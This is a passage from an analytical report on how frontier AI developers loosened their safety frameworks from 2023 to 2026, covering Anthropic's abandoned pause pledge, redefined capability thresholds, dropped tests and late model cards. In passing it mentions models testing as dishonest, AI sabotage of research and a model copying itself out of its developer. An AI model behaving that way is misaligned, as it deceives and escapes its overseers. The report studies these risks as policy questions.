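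Version 2.2, from May 2025, still contained a firm promise to pause. If a model needed stronger protection against theft than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model of equal or greater ability. If a model came to need that protection during training, Anthropic would pause until the security was ready. The company activated its stricter safeguards the same month and later reported that it had done so alone and at reasonable cost. The promise therefore remained from 2023 to 2025, though in a looser form.

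| Version | What Anthropic promised if safeguards were not ready | What could release it from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling or delay deployment | An extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Use equally good interim measures, or else restrict the model; pause training in a stated case | A competitor at the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
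| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay if it has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors are demonstrably careful and it falls short of them | Losing the lead, or one careless competitor |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, and "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | The same |

### The new promise in version 3.0

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

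If a model could help a well-funded group create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model have security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves. But on its own, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now and extend them to more uses of the model. It also promises to identify the most worrying ways of making such a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments.

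What remains of the promise to wait is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors do have such models, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can, but only if it has strong evidence that all those competitors are careful. Under the same appendix, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

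Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and needs nine more months to show that it is safe. If the nearest competitor is two years behind, Anthropic has to wait the full nine months. If the competitor is six months behind, the lead might stop being significant after four months, and Anthropic could then go ahead with five months of safety work unfinished. If two competitors have already caught up and only one of them is careful, Anthropic does not have to wait.

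Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it usually won't have to delay when it is uncertain about them. The company acknowledges that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement. Outsiders will have even less information, so they will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has kept this promise.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because competitors already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who can appoint directors, must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it did to warn the public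 and encourage regulation.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals such as finding new ways to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers. It describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It will report whether it met them, but missing one does not prevent it from going ahead with the next model.

### What changed after version 3.0

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. The company first added this sentence in April and described the change as mostly a clarification. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but a promise to consider pausing is far weaker than its 2023 promise to pause.

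Two of the later revisions mainly affect oversight. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to share completely unredacted reports with all regular staff, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. (The revision in May mainly concerned the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.)

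Anthropic also redefined "highly capable", which changes when the duty to delay can begin. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic said it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. In that case, the appendix would not require a leading company to delay.

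### Meta's rule for high-risk models

Under Meta's 2025 framework, the rule for a model that reached the "high" risk level was "do not release". In April 2026, Meta changed the rule to "deploy with mitigations", provided the evidence supports doing so.

The change is smaller than the two phrases suggest. Under the first framework, Meta could already release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, so "do not release" meant a delay until then. The new wording makes release the expected outcome. This could matter when a launch date is close and the evidence is incomplete, although a strict reading of the condition would still prevent public release. Meta's change is therefore a much weaker example than Anthropic's version 3.0 of a company giving up a promise to wait.

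### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy no longer worked. The first was that the policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

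Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But ambiguous results gave it little evidence to persuade them, and it found the American government more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cited found that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable states, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

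These problems would matter less if Anthropic had no competitors, because it could wait until it had better tests and stronger security. In the policy, Anthropic says a "collective action problem" drove the change. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen".

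Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasized the company's own position more. He told TIME, in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He added that a company that stopped while others continued would "most likely lose relevance as an innovator". Kaplan denied that the new policy was a U-turn.

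Kaplan's remarks are better evidence of competitive pressure than the OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses, which concern how much those companies' safeguards would achieve. He was talking about Anthropic falling behind, which he presented as a loss for safety because the company would no longer understand the most advanced technology. Falling behind would also be a commercial loss.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the development of version 3.0, defends the change more enthusiastically. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes one of his arguments, which is that the old policy gave the company a bad incentive. Anthropic might have to pause if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so it had a strong reason to conclude otherwise. A company that can report a high risk without having to pause may describe the risk more honestly.

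Karnofsky also argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding commitments well. A company may commit to a demanding measure that turns out to achieve little, while more useful safety work goes undone. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances. In the current political climate, though, he expects that it would make Anthropic look alarmist and that some competitors would treat it as an opportunity.

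The argument about incentives is the most persuasive part of this defence, because a test is less informative when the people running it have a lot to lose from one of the results. But the argument also supports having someone else run the test. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, and a Risk Report requires outside review only if it covers such a model and leaves out important information.

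### The charge of a broken promise

Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promise, which he considers much better than quietly breaking it later. He still thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments, including Anthropic's new ones.

The written policy gives Anthropic a reasonable defence. The company could always revise the policy, which since October 2024 had included an exception for careless competitors. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) who were giving their own views, conclude that this made all the old commitments "conditional in principle". Mowshowitz replies that the exception read like a provision for emergencies. It applied only if another developer had reached the threshold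 first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first.

Anthropic's employees had also described the promise as firmer than the defence implies. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions "are very clear" and quoted the sentence about pausing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. That is one person's recollection, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely confirms the impression. He wrote that much of the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

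Hubinger says he meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is a fair point about the wording, but a promise to pause would have reassured few people if they had expected the company to withdraw it before it could apply. Anthropic did not breach its policy by revising it, but Mowshowitz's charge is convincing insofar as the company benefited from a stronger impression than the policy justified.

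Thomas also says that staff could read preliminary discussions of a new approach as early as January 2025. Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2 after that, and both still included a promise to pause. The decision to drop the promise therefore falls outside the period from 2023 to 2025, but the company was already considering it for most of 2025. Thomas does not suggest that Anthropic broke the promise in the meantime.

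Some critics do not think Anthropic should have kept its word. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz writes that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. These critics want the company to lose some trust for making the promise, so that the next company is more careful about making one.

Williams and Freund were fairly negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and offer something else. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

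They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public attention, and a pause would have been a convincing warning. A Risk Report that describes a serious danger and explains why the company is going ahead would not have the same effect. Chris Painter of METR similarly worried that without a fixed line, the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

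Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. Neither promise would have depended on what competitors did, which weakens the argument that competition left Anthropic with no choice. Competition explains why the company gave up a promise that might have stopped its research for years, but not why it replaced that promise mostly with reports and goals.

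### Requests for a coordinated slowdown

Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's leaders had rarely told the public how serious the situation was. Over the rest of 2026, Anthropic and some people at OpenAI became much more vocal.

Around the time of version 3.0, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. It warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if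 society struggles* (2026). Under the proposal, governments and developers would decide together when to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

By September, some of the warnings came from people responsible for the research. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no company had solved how to align and monitor AI well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The American government was unwilling to organise a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not.

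Later that month, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in December. The accord gives the companies some assurance that their competitors will bear similar costs. But they pay for the teams and auditors themselves, and the accord is voluntary, like the White House pledge of 2023.

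Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company committed unilaterally to let outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees, and that the accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry. He also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and govern the overall pace of development. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

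*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Amodei published the essay on 30 November, he also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. He said the company would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's October roadmap also includes plans for a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

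There are reasons to doubt these appeals. In a post on X quoted by Axios, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company can sincerely want one law and oppose another, but asking for restraint in general is much easier than supporting a particular bill that would restrain the company.

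### No delay and cost shifting

Anthropic's record from 2023 to 2025 is only a weak partial hit for the no-delay prediction, because the company gave up part of its promise to wait in October 2024 and kept the rest. Version 3.0 is a clear partial hit, but it came in February 2026 and belongs to the later check. Anthropic abandoned the promise before it had to choose between waiting and releasing a dangerous model, so the change doesn't show which it would have chosen. Meta's new rule, also from 2026, is another weak partial hit.

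Version 3.0 also counts as a full hit for the general prediction, because Anthropic weakened a commitment and gave competition as the reason. But the circumstances differed from those in the games, where players abandoned caution near the end, when they were close to winning. Anthropic changed its policy in advance, because of a situation that it said had not yet arisen, and at a time when Mowshowitz thought it was arguably in the lead.

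The games were better at predicting which kind of promise developers would drop, because they had cast more doubt on promises to hold back alone than on joint pauses. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone and kept one to wait if all its competitors are careful. The games' prediction was more specific than a general guess that commitments would weaken, although a model of developers racing each other would also lead to it. Anthropic also kept a promise to wait while it has a significant lead, which goes against what players did. If the company ever delays a finished model for that reason, it will be strong evidence that the games exaggerated how unwilling developers are to wait.

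Critics also predicted some of what happened. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said he had predicted years earlier that competitive pressure would erode such commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that they abandon safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". He described the direction of the change well, but Anthropic acted before keeping its promise required a sacrifice.

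Anthropic gave up the promise in version 3.0 because its competitors had not made an equivalent one, which is a partial hit for cost shifting. Its later appeals to governments and competitors to join a slowdown make this a full hit for 2026. A company that pauses mainly loses ground to its competitors. If Anthropic stops alone for three months, it loses three months to each of them, but if they all stop, it loses no ground. Its appeals are therefore requests for others to bear part of the burden of its own caution.

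The games still don't match these events exactly. Companies in Intelligence Rising often asked for lighter regulation, whereas Amodei is asking for laws that would bind his own company, and he wants states to be free to go further than the federal government in most areas. Anthropic also accepted outside evaluators, a waiting period and a delay in training before any law required them, while the players usually tried to get others to share such burdens before taking them on.

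## Capability thresholds and required tests made looser

A developer that has promised a safeguard for models that reach a capability threshold can weaken that commitment without changing the safeguard. It can redefine the threshold so that fewer models reach it, or run fewer of the tests that would show that a model has reached it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all made changes of this kind since October 2024.

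Zhu counted 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, some looser and some stricter, and noticed that numbers were repeatedly removed from these provisions. Numbers help outsiders notice a weakening because, as Stelling and colleagues argue, an explicit limit gives them a fixed point of comparison.

| Developer and date | Before | After | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests after three months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | Full tests after six months | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
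| OpenAI, April 2025 | The framework tracks persuasion | Other policies deal with persuasion | It does not fit the new criteria |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety tests of fine-tuned models | Versions of a model below "High" ordinarily need no extra measures | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | None |
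| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security against most insiders | Security only against insiders who cannot get access to systems that process model weights | Theft by the other insiders adds little risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside red-teamers test the safeguards | A weaker promise about who does the testing | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x" | A model that "has been used" to do so, with no figure | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
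| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months | A report every three to six months | None for dropping the fourfold trigger |
| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty below 50% on the MASK test | A standard of acceptable risk without a number | None |

### One model under Google DeepMind's old and new thresholds

Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research used to cover a model that could double the pace of AI progress, even if nobody had yet used it that way. Since September 2025, the threshold has covered only a model that someone has used to speed up progress substantially.

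Suppose Google finishes a model in January, and a trial with a few research teams suggests that it would let the company make a year's progress, at the 2020 to 2024 pace, in six months. All of Google's teams start using the model in March, and by September the company can see that the pace has doubled. The model reaches the threshold in January under the old wording, because it can double the pace, but in September at the earliest under the new wording. Under the new wording, Google therefore has no duty under this threshold to protect the model more strongly during those eight months.

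A threshold should give the company time to prepare, but Google's acceleration threshold now takes effect only after the acceleration has begun. Google may choose to act sooner, and its separate threshold for fully automating a research team still depends on what a model could do.

The missing "can" probably matters more than the missing number, which Zhu focuses on. The number was only an example, so it never strictly bound Google. The new baseline, "historical rates", is also ambiguous. If it includes recent years in which AI tools had already raised the pace by half, doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace would exceed the baseline by only a third. If it includes slower years before 2020, the threshold is easier to reach than before.

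Google's announcement, as Zhu describes it, does not suggest that the old threshold had stopped working. Google could argue that nobody can measure a doubling of AI progress reliably, and Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Anthropic uses a doubling in its own threshold for automated research. It rewrote the definition in April and July 2026, and admitted in its July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it kept the doubling. OpenAI also kept a number in its "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, which covers a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

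### Persuasion, dishonesty and other dropped categories

Before April 2025, OpenAI's framework treated persuasion as one of its main risks. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI then said it would stop assessing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for instance to swing an election. OpenAI still prohibits using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it looks for misuse after release. But the framework no longer requires OpenAI to hold back a model because of how persuasive it is.

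OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm, and that harm must be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion from the tracked capabilities.

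An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that the change seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapon. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. They could both be right, since a company may have good reason to drop a poor test for a growing danger. Some evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI removed a measure that worked badly, but it put nothing comparable in its place. Anthropic had also left persuasion out of its commitments, on the grounds that researchers did not yet understand it well enough.

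OpenAI made a smaller change to how it treats nuclear weapons and two kinds of autonomous behaviour, moving them into a new group of "research categories". It promises to study these capabilities and develop tests for them, but they no longer have thresholds. OpenAI said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Anthropic had a similar list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and in May 2025 the only entry was sophisticated cyberattacks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep such a list, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account.

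xAI's limit on dishonesty was one of the few thresholds that an outsider could check with a single number. By the end of June 2026, xAI had replaced the limit with criteria for acceptable risk that include "a margin of security". It also dropped a plan to set limits for other tests. Under the old text, anyone could see that xAI's coding model had exceeded the limit and ask the company to explain itself. Under the new text, the same result would prove nothing, because xAI decides how much dishonesty is acceptable.

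The old limit was generous, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass. It also didn't stop xAI from releasing a model that had tested as dishonest, because xAI had decided not to apply the limit to that model. A lower limit and a clear rule about which models it covered would have dealt with both problems.

### Models that OpenAI ordinarily exempts

OpenAI put one of its most significant changes to testing in a footnote. If a model did not reach the "High" threshold, new versions made from it "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. This covers versions made by fine-tuning (training the model further, often for a particular purpose), distillation (training another, usually smaller, model to imitate it) or quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely so that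 it needs less computing power to run).

The exemption makes sense for a compressed copy, which will rarely be more capable than the original. Exempting fine-tuned models is riskier, because the purpose of fine-tuning may be to make a model better at something. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. The exemption is also partly circular, because tests for dangerous abilities are the best way to find out whether those abilities have increased. OpenAI could still notice an increase through other tests, and its Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

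OpenAI also bases how thoroughly it tests a model on how much access outsiders will have. It gives the example of fine-tuning a model during testing if it plans to release the weights. Ordinary users of a model on OpenAI's servers cannot retrain it freely, so skipping this step for such a model saves effort and adds little risk, unless someone steals the weights and fine-tunes the model themselves.

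Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who played the AI in the AI 2027 exercise, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. He was glad overall that it had updated its framework, but wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". "Quietly" is fair, because OpenAI left this change out of its twelve-item changelog.

OpenAI gave no reason for the exemption itself. It said it was releasing models more often and so needed tests that "scale", meaning mainly automated tests, with slower expert studies when necessary. Of the explanations in the table, this one comes closest to citing commercial pressure. But OpenAI attributed the faster releases to technical advances rather than to its rivals, and it did not claim that testing fine-tuned models had stopped being useful.

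### How often Anthropic has to test

Anthropic's early policies tied testing partly to effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have if trained with four times the computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic kept a fourfold increase as a trigger for testing but extended the testing interval for fine-tuning and similar improvements from three months to six.

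Anthropic said the three-month interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Its most recent tests had finished three days late, according to Anthropic's version history, and some had left out basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Of all these changes, this one has the best evidence that the old measure was working badly. Hiring more testers might also have helped, but a thorough test every six months could well reveal more than a hurried one every three.

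In the same revision, Anthropic stopped requiring its tests to leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It had never fully met this requirement. The company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and said that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

The fourfold trigger lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic switched to its regular Risk Reports. Zhu found that the announcement never mentioned dropping the trigger. Anthropic's own figures make it possible to estimate how much this matters. In May 2025 it estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms multiplied its effect by another 2.8. Together these make about 11.8-fold growth a year, so the time needed for a fourfold increase would be:

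ln 4 / ln 11.8 ≈ 0.56 years

That is nearly seven months, so at this pace a report every six months comes slightly sooner than the old trigger would have required one. The trigger would have mattered more if progress sped up. If two years of progress took only one year, effective compute would quadruple in a little over three months, and it could grow almost twelvefold between reports.

Anthropic partly covers this case by promising a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and it has a similar rule for some models used only inside the company. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, whereas the old policy gave a figure. The company had warned in 2025 that measuring effective compute was still an open research question, so the old trigger may have been unreliable. Anthropic did not give that as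 the reason for dropping the trigger, and has not replaced it with another measure.

### Fewer guarantees of outside testing

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for deeper testing. Since April 2025, it has promised to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The old promise was vague about how much access outsiders would get, but it did not depend on OpenAI's opinion of each release. None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this change.

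xAI weakened its promise to have outside red-teamers test its safeguards in August 2025. Zhu treated this as a change in who has to act, and xAI published no account of the revision. Neither company claimed that outside testing had failed.

A "High" result can delay a release, so OpenAI has an incentive to find that its models fall below a threshold. Karnofsky saw much the same incentive in Anthropic's old promise to pause. If OpenAI also decides when outsiders may test a model, those outsiders are less likely to catch a mistake in OpenAI's favor.

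### Whom Anthropic's security has to stop

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of people its level 3 security standard required it to protect model weights from. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under that standard, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

In its March policy, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May it narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk", meaning risk from employees who have no access to systems that process model weights and cannot request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection from the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic called the number of people who might be capable of such a theft relatively small but gave no figure.

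The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) welcomed the new protections but objected that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies should work. The charge of secrecy is weak because Anthropic published a marked-up copy and described the change in its changelog, although it called the revision minor.

The timing of the change is harder to dismiss. Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether its security would have met the March standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lowered the requirement to fit its security, as Greenblatt suspected, or because it had decided the requirement was unnecessary. It had been planning the new security since at least October 2024, when it proposed replacing permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access. The May wording also excludes people who can get temporary access.

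Anthropic gave a substantive reason for removing this protection. It thought the main biological danger at this level was that many people might use an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak that works on almost any question than through theft. For models that automate AI research, it worried more about sabotage by the AI than about theft. Anthropic somewhat underestimates the biological risk from theft, because a thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy. Even if Anthropic is right, it removed the protection because it thought the danger was small, not because the protection had failed.

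The company had narrowed its idea of security once before. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the 2023 policy covered "containment", including the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company, while the October 2024 version covered only security. The change made little practical difference because the earlier policy did little about that risk at level 3.

### How much the games foresaw

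These changes count as a partial hit for the general prediction. All four companies made commitments less binding, but none named a competitor as the reason, and players in the games had no thresholds to redefine. Someone who always predicted a weakening would have done just as well. xAI's new standard for dishonesty and Anthropic's dropped trigger belong to the later check of 2026, where they also count as a partial hit.

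The games predicted the changes in testing better than the changes in thresholds. Company teams in Intelligence Rising put most of their researchers into capabilities and the rest into safety. A company that tests fewer models, or tests them less often, also saves staff time. Changing the definition of a dangerous model may save some testing too, but it mainly changes what the company has promised the public it will do after the test, and the players had made no such promise.

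The secret-breach prediction was partly right about OpenAI's footnote, OpenAI's weaker promise of outside access and both of xAI's changes, because neither company told readers about them. It was wrong about persuasion, Anthropic's longer testing interval and the narrower security standard, because the companies announced those changes.

The prediction that safety work would come late remains untested in Anthropic's case, because there is no public record of when Anthropic did its security work. Its security change superficially resembles the last-minute scramble for safety in the games, but Anthropic could change how much work its policy required, while the players could only finish the missing work or deploy without it.

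## Models released without the promised safety documents

Between February and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released at least one new model without a system card, and none of them had first changed its pledge to report on its models. In that respect, these releases are closer than the edited frameworks to what players did in Intelligence Rising, where a team that cheated on a treaty also didn't change its text.

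Critics quickly accused Google in particular of breaking its promises. But the pledges set no date for publishing a report and cover only the most capable models, so whether a release broke them depends on exactly what the company had promised.

| Model | First release | Safety document | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | By 7 February 2025 | System card, weeks later | The card would come before wider access |
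| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card, 16 April | Google tested the model before release, and a fuller report would follow |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | It is not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | None in the first week, a card later | An adviser denied that xAI had skipped tests for dangerous capabilities |

### Three weeks without a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

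In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), described the first version of the model as experimental and as Google's most intelligent model. He said it had entered LMArena, a public ranking of AI models, in first place "by a significant margin". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* reported that the announcement never mentioned safety and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

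Besides the White House and Seoul pledges, Google had agreed in October 2023 to report on its models under a G7 code of conduct. The government had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes that this did not undo the companies' voluntary White House commitments.

On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". Google had still not published one a week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. They had also asked Google whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model. Google did not answer, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini to test.

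Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch, but left much of the detail for later reports. It said it would publish a technical report once per model family, with the next one to follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. Separate reports would cover tests for dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as what happened when testers tried to trick the model into helping with biological weapons. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he considered two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until all its users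 had the model. The schedule in the card makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the first. Either way, the model was available to people weeks before any information about its risks.

### OpenAI's deep research and GPT-4.1

In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, dated 7 February 2025, OpenAI said it would publish a system card for deep research, its tool for long research tasks, "before we expand access". Some people could already use the tool by then. Nolan and Kahn criticise OpenAI for publishing the card weeks after the launch, but OpenAI had promised only to publish it before widening access. If it did so, it kept its promise, although the first users had no card to read.

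An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get its own system card because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI did publish a system card for o3 and o4-mini, which it released on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. Its reasoning models, including these two, beat GPT-4.1 on many tests.

However, OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had found posed some risks, though not enough to make it unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan point out that without a report, nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had not.

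### Grok 4 and xAI's own deadline

xAI gave outsiders the least information at launch. The day after the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Grok 4 had no model card and wrote that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on its models. A week later there was still no card, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

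Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, argued that xAI's conduct was worse than Google's or OpenAI's because those companies had at least tested their models and documented the results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism reports both remarks and quotes an anonymous researcher who tested the chatbot and found "no meaningful safety guardrails". Given their affiliations, neither Marks nor Hendrycks was a neutral witness. A card published at launch would probably have shown whether xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities.

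xAI had no finished safety framework at the time either. In a draft dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". Many of the thresholds in the draft were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology skills. The draft also applied only to models that were not yet in development. If xAI was already working on Grok 4 in February, the draft did not cover it.

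xAI's three months ran out on 10 May without a new version. The Midas Project noticed the missed deadline, and Çelebi (2025) reported it in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI (2025) published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late and 42 days after it released Grok 4. One new limit required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI developed the test for this limit with an outside biosecurity group, which takes time, but it could have set provisional numbers in February.

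In both versions, xAI says only that it "may publish" its test results after major releases. In the August version, xAI also argues that putting its models on the social network X makes their workings transparent, because the public can see what the models do and comment on it. This could quickly expose a rude or dishonest chatbot, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, since people who want that help are unlikely to ask for it in public.

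### Companies that missed the Seoul deadline

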